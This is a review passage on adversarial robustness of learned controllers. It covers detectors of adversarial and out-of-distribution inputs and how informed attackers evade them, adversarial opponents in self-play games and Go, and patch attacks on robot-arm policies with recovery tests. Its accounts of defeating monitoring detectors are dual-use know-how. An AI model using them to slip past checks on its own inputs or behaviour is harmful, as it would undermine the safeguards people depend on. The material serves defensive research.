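A controller has to act on each input as it arrives, so a test that needs 50 suspicious inputs is of limited use. At ten images per second, a car would drive for five seconds before the batch was complete. The test also assumes independent samples, but successive video frames closely resemble each other. If an attacker alters only a few images in each batch, the test is less likely to detect them.

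### An extra class for single inputs

Grosse and colleagues added an "outlier" output to a classifier. They first trained an ordinary classifier and computed adversarial examples against it. They then trained a new classifier on the original data and these adversarial examples, which they labelled as outliers.

On digits, the new classifier put more than 99.7% of examples from the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, into the outlier class. It did the same for 83.8% of examples from a slower attack that changes selected pixels. It wrongly labelled about 0.5% of ordinary digits as outliers. On the Android data, the outlier class didn't make the slower attack fail more often, but the attack had to change an average of 5.8 features instead of 2.3.

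A classifier trained only on examples from the quick attack detected 9.6% of those from the slower one, whereas one trained on the slower attack detected 96.6% of the quick attack's examples at a typical strength. The classifiers had apparently learned to assign the extra class to particular attacks, rather than to anything outside the training distribution. Their training examples for that class included no other unfamiliar inputs, such as letters or photographs.

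### Attackers who know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, including both of Grosse and colleagues' methods. An attacker who knew which detector was in use could evade all ten. Against Grosse and colleagues' method of adding an extra class for adversarial examples, the attack succeeded every time on images of digits, and it changed the images only about 10% more on average than it did without the defence.

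Six of the ten detectors, including the batch test, were much less effective than believed even when the attacker didn't know about them. Against a stronger attack, the batch test found no significant difference with 100 images of digits or with 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such attacks defeat their approach, but add that the attacks take more computation.

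Carlini and Wagner also examined why some detectors had seemed to work. In normal digit images, the pixels near the border are almost always zero, while typical attacks make them slightly positive. A detector could use this difference, but it exists only because of how that dataset was assembled, and an attacker could avoid it by leaving the border alone. On CIFAR-10, the same detector did not distinguish normal images from adversarial ones.

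Another detector estimated the density of the training data in the network's last hidden layer and flagged images in low-density regions. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image had a higher estimated density than the original 80% of the time, so by that measure the attack usually made the image more typical.

These experiments cover classifiers of small images, so they don't directly measure how well a robot's monitor would work. An image that evades a detector may also still be outside the training distribution, since it could differ from the training images in ways that none of the ten detectors measured.

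### Leaving the manifold and staying on it

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) measured how far adversarial examples lie from the data manifold. They built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, using a program to shift, slant, resize and rotate the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They could then search for the program settings that produced the legitimate image closest to each adversarial example, and measure the distance between the two.

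For ordinary adversarial examples, the closest legitimate image was almost always the original, so nearly all of the change pointed away from the manifold. The same was true of real handwritten characters, although the researchers had to approximate that manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours. These results support Grosse and colleagues' hypothesis for ordinary attacks.

Adversarial examples for the letter images are likely to lie off the training manifold, as with the road images earlier. The program varied each letter in only six continuous ways, but each image has 784 pixels, so most pixel changes produce an image the program could not have generated.

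Stutz and colleagues then restricted the attack to the manifold by changing the settings instead of the pixels. A successful attack might slant a letter slightly so that the network misreads it but a person still recognises it. Such examples were harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, but they existed in every dataset they tested.

The letters provide the best evidence because their manifold is known. The evidence from real images is weaker because the researchers used generative networks to approximate the manifold. They acknowledge that some of the resulting images may not lie on the true manifold and that most of the altered faces weren't very realistic.

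The effect of more training data supports the distinction. As Stutz and colleagues increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, errors on normal test images fell, and so did the success rate of attacks restricted to the manifold. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. This is why they regard on-manifold adversarial examples as generalisation errors. A detector that looks for departures from the training distribution can't be relied on to find these examples, because the distribution could have produced them without any attacker.

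On-manifold changes raise an extra difficulty for controllers. Stutz and colleagues count an altered image as adversarial only if its original class is still the most probable one, so turning a 5 into a 6 doesn't count. Steering has no such classes. If the camera image is changed into a realistic view from 0.1 m further left, the earlier problem of one reading with two right commands returns, because the right command depends on whether the car is really there.

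### Perturbations that hide a novel input

Small changes can also defeat detectors built to flag ordinary novel inputs. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) perturbed novel images to make them look familiar to a detector, and familiar images to make them look novel. They changed each colour value by at most one step on the 256-step scale, about a sixteenth of what Kalra and colleagues allowed in their attacks on robot policies.

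The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar images, then measured how many novel images it also accepted. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the best existing detector wrongly accepted 4.17% of novel images without an attack and 99.02% with one. The researchers perturbed the familiar images too, so an attacker who could alter only novel ones might be less successful.

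The paper's own method applies adversarial training to both familiar images and a large collection of unrelated ones. In its best version, the detector accepted 4.48% of novel images without an attack and 41.59% with one. The rate under attack rose to 78.46% when the attack could change each pixel value by up to four steps. The problem was much smaller when the familiar images were traffic signs. In that test, an attack limited to one step per pixel value got 14.14% of novel images past the best existing detector and 0.69% past the new one.

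Chen and colleagues also argue that adversarial examples made from familiar images should count as in-distribution, because the perturbation doesn't change what the image shows. Grosse and colleagues hold the opposite view. To support their argument, Chen and colleagues ran ordinary adversarial examples through nine detectors. On CIFAR-10, the detectors flagged between 4% and 13% of them as novel, which is not much better than the 5% of normal familiar images that the threshold already rejects.

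This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these detectors rely on the classifier's confidence, and attacks of this type usually make a classifier confident in a wrong answer. The detectors could therefore miss adversarial images even if those images lie well off the manifold, as Stutz and colleagues' measurements suggest they do. Much of the disagreement is about whether "distribution" refers to exact pixel values or to what an image depicts.

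### Newer detectors under attack

The experiments above date from 2017 to 2020 and used older networks. Newer detectors resist some attacks better, but tests from 2025 and 2026 still show large losses.

Several of these tests report the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random novel image as more unusual than a random familiar one. Chance is 50%. *RODEO* (2025) reports that its detector scored 93.1% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training but 0.0% under attack, which means the attack completely reversed the ranking. With adversarial training, the detector scored 87.4% on unaltered images and 70.2% under attack. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests a hardened detector of unusual images against an attacker who takes its whole defence into account. On one dataset, the detector's score fell from 97.7% to 67.1%.

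*TriScore* (2026) tests its detector on four image classifiers, with the threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of familiar images. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that the classifier got wrong and the detector missed:

| Classifier | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker targets both |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
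| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

Swin-T looks the safest of the four models if the attacker ignores the detector, but it is the most vulnerable if the attacker targets both the model and the detector. An engineer who ran only the first test would have chosen the worst model. According to the paper, its detector isn't robust to the combined attack.

The original hypothesis is still in use. *GPromptShield* (2026) describes a defence for graph data that treats links added by an attacker as inherently out-of-distribution. The paper also explains that many earlier defences failed because they looked for a specific property of attacked data, which an attacker who knew about it could avoid.

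Perturbations can also help detect accidental novelty. The detector in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) relies on the observation that a small perturbation tends to change the score of a familiar image less than that of a novel one. It searches for the perturbation that lowers an image's score most and uses that lowest score to decide whether the image is novel. This search doesn't make the detector safe from an attacker who chooses the input.

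A detector's performance on accidentally novel images is a very poor guide to its performance under attack. At the rates Chen and colleagues measured, the best existing detector they tested would miss about 42 of 1,000 novel images encountered by accident, but about 990 if someone had perturbed them. For a robot in a locked warehouse, the miss rate on accidental novelty may be the one that matters, and adversarial training could increase it, as RODEO's lower score on unaltered images suggests. If an attacker can influence what the robot sees, its monitor needs testing against attacks designed by someone who knows how the monitor works.

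### A detector and a second policy for controllers

The detector that Xiong and colleagues pair with an auxiliary policy doesn't measure how unusual a robot's state is. It learns from simulated attacks, which are small physical shifts of the robot, to recognise states from which the original policy will get into trouble. They build this defence, which they call a shield, as follows:

1. Their search for harmful shifts, described earlier, produces a collection of safe and unsafe simulated runs.
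2. Every state in a safe run gets the label "safe", and every state after the shift in an unsafe run gets the label "unsafe". A classifier trained on these labels becomes the detector.
3. An auxiliary policy learns by reinforcement learning. It earns a reward when the detector classifies its state as safe, and a further reward for keeping a margin from danger, such as holding the robot's body well above a minimum height.
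4. In operation, the original policy acts unless the detector flags the current state, in which case the auxiliary policy acts.

The method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, but it doesn't require access to the controller's internals or the robot's equations of motion. It also assumes that the detector receives the true state. In these experiments, an attacker can push the robot but can't falsify the detector's input, so the shield hasn't been tested against the kind of attack Chen and colleagues used.

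The researchers tested the shield on 20 simulated controllers. They first measured how many attacks on the original policy it stopped, then ran a new search for unsafe states with the shield in place. These are some of the results:

| Controller | Original attacks stopped | Reduction in unsafe states found by a new search |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| Hopping robot, one of three | 97.8% | 28.0% |
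| Running robot, one of six | 92.8% | 65.2% |
| Four-legged robot, one of five | 94.3% | 93.6% |
| F-16 navigation | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 100% |

For the humanoid, the shield stopped more than 90% of the original attacks, but the new search still found over three-quarters as many unsafe states as before. The second column is therefore a much better guide to security than the first. Even the pendulum's perfect score applies only to this search, which tried a limited number of candidate shifts.

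Xiong and colleagues give two reasons why the shield can fail. No policy can recover from some states, such as when a robot already has too much forward momentum to avoid falling. The detector also learned only from attacks that the search found, so it may misjudge states unlike those. The shield reduced ordinary performance modestly, with the average reward changing by about 6%.

A state that is dangerous for one controller may not be dangerous for another controller of the same robot. In one comparison of two hopping-robot controllers, only 13% of the first controller's adversarial states were also adversarial for the second. A monitor that compared states with a single shared log would give both controllers the same warnings, even though they fail in mostly different states.

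## Opponents that win by behaving unusually

An attacker can put a robot in a bad situation by behaving in a way it handles badly, without altering its sensors or pushing it. This is possible when the robot shares its surroundings with others, as a car does with drivers and pedestrians, because the attacker can be one of them. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tested this in simulated contests between two robots, and one attacker won most of its games while lying on the floor.

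### The games and the attack

The contests took place in a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line while another humanoid blocks it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids wrestle in a ring, and the first to fall loses. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots. Each robot observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

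The victims were policies that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play and released in 2018. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, policies improve by playing one another. During training, each policy played randomly chosen older versions of its opponent for 680 to 1,360 million time steps.

The attacker controls the opponent and nothing else. It can play the victim as often as it likes and see how the victim acts, but it can't see inside the network, and the victim has stopped learning. If the opponent takes action a in state s, the simulator draws the next state from

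T(s, a, a_v), where the victim's action a_v comes from π_v(· | s)

Since the victim's policy π_v never changes, the victim is part of the opponent's environment, and any standard reinforcement learning method can search for behaviour that beats the victim. The opponent's behaviour is limited only by what its simulated body can do, not by a size limit ε. The victim's observations are also accurate. If they show an opponent on the ground, the opponent is on the ground, so the right action is the one for the state as observed.

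Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up but lay in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without touching it.

In Sumo Humans, a player that falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of cases, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents won.

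### A runner that can't see the blocker

To find out whether the adversary worked through what the victim saw, Gleave and colleagues masked the victim's view. They replaced the opponent's joint positions with fixed values from a typical starting pose and left everything else alone. These are the results in You Shall Not Pass:

| Blocker | Wins when the runner sees it | Wins when the runner's view is masked |
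|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | About 1% |

Masking made the runner worse against a normal blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversary. An ideal decision-maker would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore whatever didn't help, but nothing ensured that the runner's network would do so.

This is strong evidence that the adversary wins by being seen rather than by getting in the way. It doesn't show that the sight of the adversary was out of distribution, because masking would remove the effect of any misleading observation, rare or familiar. Feints are common in football, for example, and they also fail against a player who can't see them.

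Gleave and colleagues also suspected that a victim is easier to fool when the opponent controls more of its observation. The opponent's joint positions take up 24 dimensions of the observation in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants, and the adversary did much worse against the ants. But the four-legged ants are also harder to topple, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of dimensions.

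### Unusual activity inside the network

The more direct evidence on distribution comes from the victim's activations, the outputs of the units inside its network. Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 activations at each of 20,000 time steps against each opponent. They then fitted a density to the recordings from games against one normal opponent, using a mixture of 20 bell-shaped clusters:

p̂(h) = Σₖ wₖ N(h; μₖ, Cₖ)

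Here h is the list of activations, and wₖ, μₖ and Cₖ are the weight, centre and spread of cluster k. A low p̂(h) means the network is responding in a way it rarely does in normal play.

The adversary produced the least likely activations of any opponent. Normal opponents from other training runs produced activations almost as likely as those from held-out recordings of the original games, except in Sumo Humans, where their activations were as unlikely as those produced by an opponent that moved at random.

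The victim's activations were unusual, but the measurement doesn't show why. Activations depend on the victim's own body as well as on its opponent. A runner that has begun to fall will probably have unusual activations whatever its opponent does, so some of the effect may be a result of losing rather than a cause of it.

Unusual behavior alone was also not enough to make the victim lose. The victim's activations were only slightly more likely against the random opponent than against the adversary, yet the random opponent won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games. An opponent that applied no force to its joints did no better. That opponent also collapses, so the adversary's success must depend on how it lies on the ground, not just on having fallen.

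In Kick and Defend, the random and motionless opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games. Those wins may be due more to the kicker's own errors than to unfamiliar states, because even a motionless goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker misses.

### What learning by self-play changes

Unlike a behaviour-cloned policy, a self-play policy trains on states it reached itself, so it has already practised recovering from many of its own mistakes. However, the states in a two-player game depend on both players, so replacing the opponent can completely change the distribution of states the victim encounters, even if the victim's policy is the same as in training.

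Self-play also makes it harder to say which states lie outside the support of the training distribution. Early in training, a policy moves more or less at random, and the victims played against old versions of their opponents, so they may have already encountered some flailing and collapsing. This could be why they coped with the random opponent. If the policies also added Gaussian noise to their actions, as such policies often do, almost any posture a body can reach had some tiny probability of occurring during training. The adversary's postures would then be out of distribution only in the looser sense of being very improbable.

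Adversarial training on perturbed inputs reuses recorded actions, whereas a victim trained against an adversarial opponent plays on from the unusual state and learns from whether it wins or loses. A cloned policy has no reward to learn from, so it would need an expert to show it what to do in that state.

### Retraining the runner

Gleave and colleagues tried this remedy in the game You Shall Not Pass. After further training against the adversary, the runner lost to it only about 10% of the time, but could no longer play competently against a normal blocker. A second runner, trained against both the adversary and a normal blocker, resisted the adversary about as well and kept most of its ordinary skill. The normal blocker won 57% of games against it, up from just under half before the further training.

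Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against each retrained runner. Both new adversaries won at least as often as the original had, and they also beat the original runner. Unlike the original adversary, they won by lying flat and tripping the runner, which requires contact. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that retraining protects against confusion, and that more rounds than the one they tried might protect against a range of opponents.

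### A Go program with a blind spot

The victims in these games were not especially good players, so they may have been vulnerable only because they lacked skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. KataGo also learned by self-play. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

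The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It was trained using 0.13% as much compute as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A hard-coded rule against early passing completely stopped this attack.

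Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack against the patched program, and the new adversary exposed a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

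This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million, which can take over an hour. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Even so, amateurs easily beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

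The problem persisted with a stronger victim. Large ring-shaped groups are better described as neglected than impossible, because they are legal and sometimes appear in human games, though rarely.

### Whether retraining held

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

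Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after much more training, along with two others. One was nine rounds in which they alternately trained an adversary and a victim, with 18% of the victim's games against the latest adversary. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new opponents against all three:

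| Defence | New opponent's method | Victim's visits per move | New opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Induces KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic, continued from the earlier adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic, from an early non-cyclic adversary | 512 | 81% |
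| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds of retraining, the victim beat all the earlier adversaries, but it lost again when the size or contents of the ring changed slightly. These changes make little difference to a human player, who can learn the general idea of a surrounded ring, whereas the network seems to have learned a collection of particular cases.

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, whereas the original cyclic attack had carried over easily to victims using more search. Training this newer adversary still took less than 5% of the victim's compute. During the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them, so Tseng and colleagues hope a faster way to find varied attacks would make retraining more effective.

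KataGo's developer had suggested that the blind spot arises because a convolutional network learns a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. The transformer result counts against this explanation, since the transformer has the same weakness despite its different structure. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program that only plays its equal may never discover strategies that a weaker but more unusual player would try. They can't rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

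It is also unclear how much of the adversaries' odd play serves to create unfamiliar positions. Another opponent of the nine-round victim begins by passing several times and wins 91.5% of games at 512 visits. *Iterated adversarial training*, a web page about these experiments, suggests that the nearly empty board might be out of distribution for KataGo or might resemble games from very early in its training, but also that the passes may just suit how this opponent plays elsewhere on the board.

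*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar, more recent evidence from another two-player game. The experiment held policies from several training algorithms fixed and trained an opponent against each. Every opponent eventually won more than half its games. A policy trained without an opponent was easier to exploit than almost all of those trained in two-player games, so practice against others helped. But none of the policies came close to a Nash equilibrium, at which no opponent could exploit them. The win rates don't show that the opponents behaved unusually, because an opponent can also win most of its games by playing well.

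### Searching for the unfamiliar

An adversary can search for unfamiliar states just as it can search for small perturbations. Random and adversarial blockers both put the runner's network in an unusual condition, but the random blocker won less than 1% of games and the adversarial one won 86%, so the search matters. A density score addresses whether a state is outside the training data, but not whether someone chose it. An alarm set to catch the adversary could easily go off for the random blocker too, in games that the runner was about to win.

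The difference also affects how engineers should test a policy. Testing the runner only against random and motionless blockers would have suggested that it handled unfamiliar opponents very well. That conclusion would be reasonable for opponents that behave strangely by accident, but to learn how the runner copes with an opponent trained to make it fail, the tester has to train one.

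## An attack whose effect outlasts it

An adversarial opponent changes the victim's situation directly, while a patch in a camera image changes it by causing the victim to make wrong movements. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues measured how much of the damage remains after the patch is removed and the same policy continues from wherever a simulated robot arm has ended up.

The policy was OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduced it as a faster and more accurate version of OpenVLA, with an average success rate of 97.1% on the LIBERO tasks. It outputs actions in chunks, and in the patch experiment each chunk had eight actions and lasted 0.4 seconds.

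Xu and colleagues, whose defence against patches appeared earlier, developed the attack. Their patch makes the policy's internal representation of the image as different as possible from the normal one and disrupts its match with the instruction, without aiming for any particular movement. Wu and colleagues placed a 50-by-50-pixel patch, about 5% of the image, in both camera views.

When the patch stayed in view for the whole episode, success fell from 91% to 9% on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten longer tasks, and from 94% to 20% on LIBERO-Goal, another set of ten. With a patch of random pixels, success was 80% on LIBERO-Long and 95% on LIBERO-Goal. These figures don't show whether the robot failed because the patch was still misleading it or because of where the patch had already led it.

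### Recoverability

To isolate the second effect, Wu and colleagues defined a recovery function:

Q_π(s, H) = probability that policy π completes the task within H steps, starting from state s with no patch

Suppose a patch on the lane-keeping car's camera makes the clone steer right at 0.4 m/s wherever the car is. After two seconds, the car is 0.8 m from the centre. If the patch then disappears and the clone follows the expert's rule from there, it needs 0.49 seconds to get back within 0.3 m of the centre. If the task is to do so before time runs out, Q is 1 when a full second remains and 0 when only 0.4 seconds remain. If the clone instead steers further outward from 0.8 m, Q is 0 however much time is left.

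The policy and the simulator in the experiment were deterministic, so Q was either 0 or 1 for each saved state. The recovery rate is the share of episodes in which Q was 1.

Recoverability depends on the policy as well as the state. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected states from the failed runs of four policies and had several policies continue from them. In one simulator, policies recovered in 15% to 20% of trials from states their own failures had produced, while other policies recovered from the same states in 58% to 70%. Some of this gap was inevitable, because a state was collected only if the policy that reached it had gone on to fail.

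### Restoring the same moment

A fair comparison requires resuming an episode exactly where it stopped. Wu and colleagues found that LIBERO's standard snapshot omits the gripper's internal command, the sensor readings from the moment of saving, and some variables that control the fixtures' position and appearance. Without the gripper command, the first action after resuming could change by 0.148 on the policy's normalised scale. Without the fixture variables, the colour values of some pixels could differ by up to 198 out of 255, about twelve times the largest change Kalra and colleagues allowed in their attacks.

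The researchers added the missing items and accepted a saved state only if the resumed run repeated the original actions, stopped at the same step and had the same outcome. RoboRecover uses a looser check. It replays the recorded actions from the start of the episode and accepts the result if the gripper and the objects are within 2 mm of their original positions, among other conditions.

The saved states contained no memory from inside the policy, and the resumed runs still matched, so any lasting effect of the patch must lie in the simulated robot and its surroundings. Some agents carry an internal memory from one observation to the next, and they could keep making mistakes after an attack because that memory is wrong, even if their physical state is fine. *ARB4WM* (2026) describes a similar test for such agents, in which the attack stops halfway through an episode.

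### Four comparisons

Because the patch didn't always affect the robot immediately, Wu and colleagues started timing it once it had, on two consecutive checks, changed the policy's actions more than a random patch usually would. They removed it at that point, or one, two or five chunks later. Five chunks last two seconds.

Each attacked episode had four counterparts, which resumed at the same step and therefore had the same time left:

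- In the clean run, nothing interfered with the robot. This checks whether enough time remained to finish the task.
- In the random-patch run, a patch of random pixels covered the same part of the image. This tests whether blocking the view is enough to cause the damage.
- In the matched-size run, there was no patch, but the researchers added an error to each action. It had the same average size as the error that the real patch had caused at that point, in a new random direction each time. This tests whether the size of the errors explains the damage.
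- The fixed-direction run used errors of the same size but kept one random direction for the whole episode. This tests whether errors do more harm simply because they keep pushing the same way.

The clean runs always succeeded. The table shows how often the others did:

| Tasks | Chunks after onset | Attack | Fixed direction | Matched size | Random patch | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
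| LIBERO-Long | 0 | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 77 |
| LIBERO-Long | 1 | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 75 |
| LIBERO-Long | 2 | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 74 |
| LIBERO-Long | 5 | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% | 69 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0 | 96.8% | 100.0% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 93 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 1 | 93.5% | 96.7% | 94.6% | 97.8% | 92 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 2 | 75.0% | 92.4% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 92 |
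| LIBERO-Goal | 5 | 39.3% | 85.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 89 |

After five chunks on LIBERO-Long, the attack left recovery 50.7 percentage points below the fixed-direction run (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3), and recovery was lower in all ten tasks. On LIBERO-Goal the gap was 46.1 points, with recovery lower in nine of the ten tasks and tied in the other.

The policy normally fails 9% of the time on LIBERO-Long, but all the clean runs in the table succeeded. This suggests that the table covers only episodes the policy would have completed without the attack, so the rates describe how often the attack made an otherwise successful run fail.

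On LIBERO-Long, the attack had already done some damage by its official onset. The median onset came six chunks after the first check, compared with at the first check on LIBERO-Goal. Errors too small or brief to count as the onset had probably already moved the arm.

### What the matched errors leave out

In a system as simple as the lane-keeping car, the fixed-direction run would reproduce the attack exactly. The patched clone always commands 0.4 m/s to the right, while the correct command is −2x, so its error is 0.4 + 2x, which grows from 0.4 m/s at the centre to 2.0 m/s at 0.8 m. Adding errors of that size to the right of the correct commands gives 0.4 m/s again, and so the same path, and adding them to the left gives the mirror image of that path.

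A robot arm can go wrong in many more ways, because each of its actions has seven values, which control the gripper's position, its rotation, and whether it opens or closes. An error in a random direction may fall largely on movements that hardly matter at that moment. The patch wasn't designed to choose harmful movements, but its errors may still have been worse for the task, or have changed with the situation in a more harmful way.

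The attack's errors were fairly consistent in direction. On LIBERO-Long, the average cosine similarity between consecutive errors was 0.81, compared with 0.37 for the random patch, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. But consistency can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-direction errors were perfectly consistent by design and the policy usually recovered from them. Wu and colleagues don't identify what else prevented recovery from the attack.

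It is also unclear how bad the resulting states were. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended at the step limit. The researchers take this as a sign that the robot ran out of time, rather than that the scene had changed irreversibly. But a permanently stuck policy would also reach the limit. Giving the failed runs more time would help distinguish slow recoveries from permanent failures.

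### A second model

Wu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with the original OpenVLA, which chooses one action at a time from a fixed set of values. It is a much weaker policy, and its success rate on LIBERO-Long was 54.2% without a patch, 24.2% with a random patch and 0.8% under attack.

At the onset, the model recovered in 29.4% of 34 episodes after the attack and 55.9% after the random patch. After the equivalent of five chunks, it recovered in 3.0% and 42.4% of 33 episodes (1 and 14 successes). So the effect doesn't depend on predicting actions in chunks. However, this test had no runs with matched action errors, so larger errors under the attack might explain the gap. The two models also share a backbone, so the results are only limited evidence about other policies.

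### Bad states without an attacker

A physical fault can also have effects that outlast it, without an attacker. The closest earlier experiment is in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (Jo, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), which temporarily locked one joint of a simulated arm. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy completed the task after the joint was released. The paper didn't compare this fault with other disturbances that caused errors of the same size, so its result doesn't show whether a locked joint does more lasting harm than they do.

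Their second finding suggests that the kind of disturbance matters. When they plotted the arm's movements on a two-dimensional map, those made with a locked joint fell in different areas from those made with random noise in the actions. They also tried a correction module that steers the arm back towards its normal path while the fault is present. With one joint locked throughout, the module raised the average success rate of a policy called π₀.₅ from 48.4% to 55.2%.

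Even without an attack, a policy's own mistakes can lead it to states from which it fails to recover, as in compounding error. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, collected over 2,000 states in which a policy had made a mistake, such as missing a grasp or knocking over an object, but could still have completed the task. OpenVLA-OFT recovered from 16% to 33% of these states, depending on the group of tasks. These rates aren't comparable to the 36.2% after five chunks of the patch attack, because Liu and colleagues included only states in which something had clearly gone wrong.

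### Training the policy to recover

Wu and colleagues also trained a recovery adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to the frozen policy. They ran the attack and saved states one, two and five chunks after it began. They kept a state only if the original policy could complete the task from there without the patch but failed with it. This left 151 of 303 candidates on LIBERO-Long and 198 of 348 on LIBERO-Goal. In these states, the adapter learned to respond to the patched image with the action the original policy would choose from the clean image. They also trained the adapter on ordinary expert examples to preserve normal performance.

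They compared the adapter with three other kinds of training, using the same number of images and training steps for each. One applied ordinary changes in colour and brightness to expert images. Another, offline adversarial fine-tuning, pasted attack patches onto images of the expert's states. The third was a version of the adapter trained only on states from the shortest attacks.

In the test, the original policy ran until one or five chunks after the attack began, then the newly trained policy took over. The switch happened at a preset time, so the test didn't depend on a monitor to detect the attack. Unlike in the first experiment, the patch stayed in view after the switch. The patches had not been used in training.

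| Training | Long, 1 chunk | Long, 5 chunks | Goal, 1 chunk | Goal, 5 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Changes in colour and brightness | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Patches on expert states | 48.7% | 21.8% | 85.7% | 45.2% |
| States from the shortest attacks | 41.0% | 21.8% | 84.5% | 40.5% |
| Full recovery adapter | 47.4% | 20.5% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

The adapter raised success on LIBERO-Long from 7.7% to 47.4% when it took over after one chunk, but only to 20.5% after five. Putting patches on expert images worked about as well in every column. Each run had only 26 or 28 episodes, and the researchers don't claim the adapter is better. None of the methods clearly reduced success when there was no attack.

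The selection rule probably explains why training on the states that the attack produces had no advantage. The adapter trained only on states from which the original policy could already recover, so it had to learn to ignore the patch rather than find new ways to recover. Adding patches to expert images teaches the same thing, and the recorded actions remain correct because the patch doesn't move anything. The researchers discarded the other states, including those that required a new action, whereas with DAgger an expert would have labeled them with the correct action.

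The effect of delay fits this explanation. In the first experiment, removing the patch after five chunks led to success in 39.3% of LIBERO-Goal episodes. The three methods that trained on patches reached 39.3% to 45.2% with the patch still in view. The comparison is rough because the episodes differ, but it suggests that these methods helped about as much as removing the patch would have and did little to repair the damage.

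Teaching a policy new ways to recover may be harder. Liu and colleagues had four people operate the simulated robot by remote control and record 3,184 recoveries from failures. Adding these to OpenVLA-OFT's training data improved its recovery rate by only about 1 to 4 percentage points. The recovery rate of another model, GR00T N1.5, rose from 5.7% to 11.6% on one group of tasks but hardly changed on two others.

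In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), moving the arm back to where it was before the disturbance changed average success by less than 3 points in either direction for four of the five policies tested. For the fifth, OpenVLA-OFT, it lowered success by 31.6 points. The test covered 20 kinds of disturbance, such as moved objects and camera failures. Nobody had optimised these against the policies, so a reset might work differently after a patch attack.

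### Hard to recover from, but not necessarily unfamiliar

The patch may have driven the robot outside the support of its training data, but the evidence for this is indirect. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the arm's starting pose, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 37.2%. A policy this sensitive to its pose could easily fail after an attack has moved the arm.

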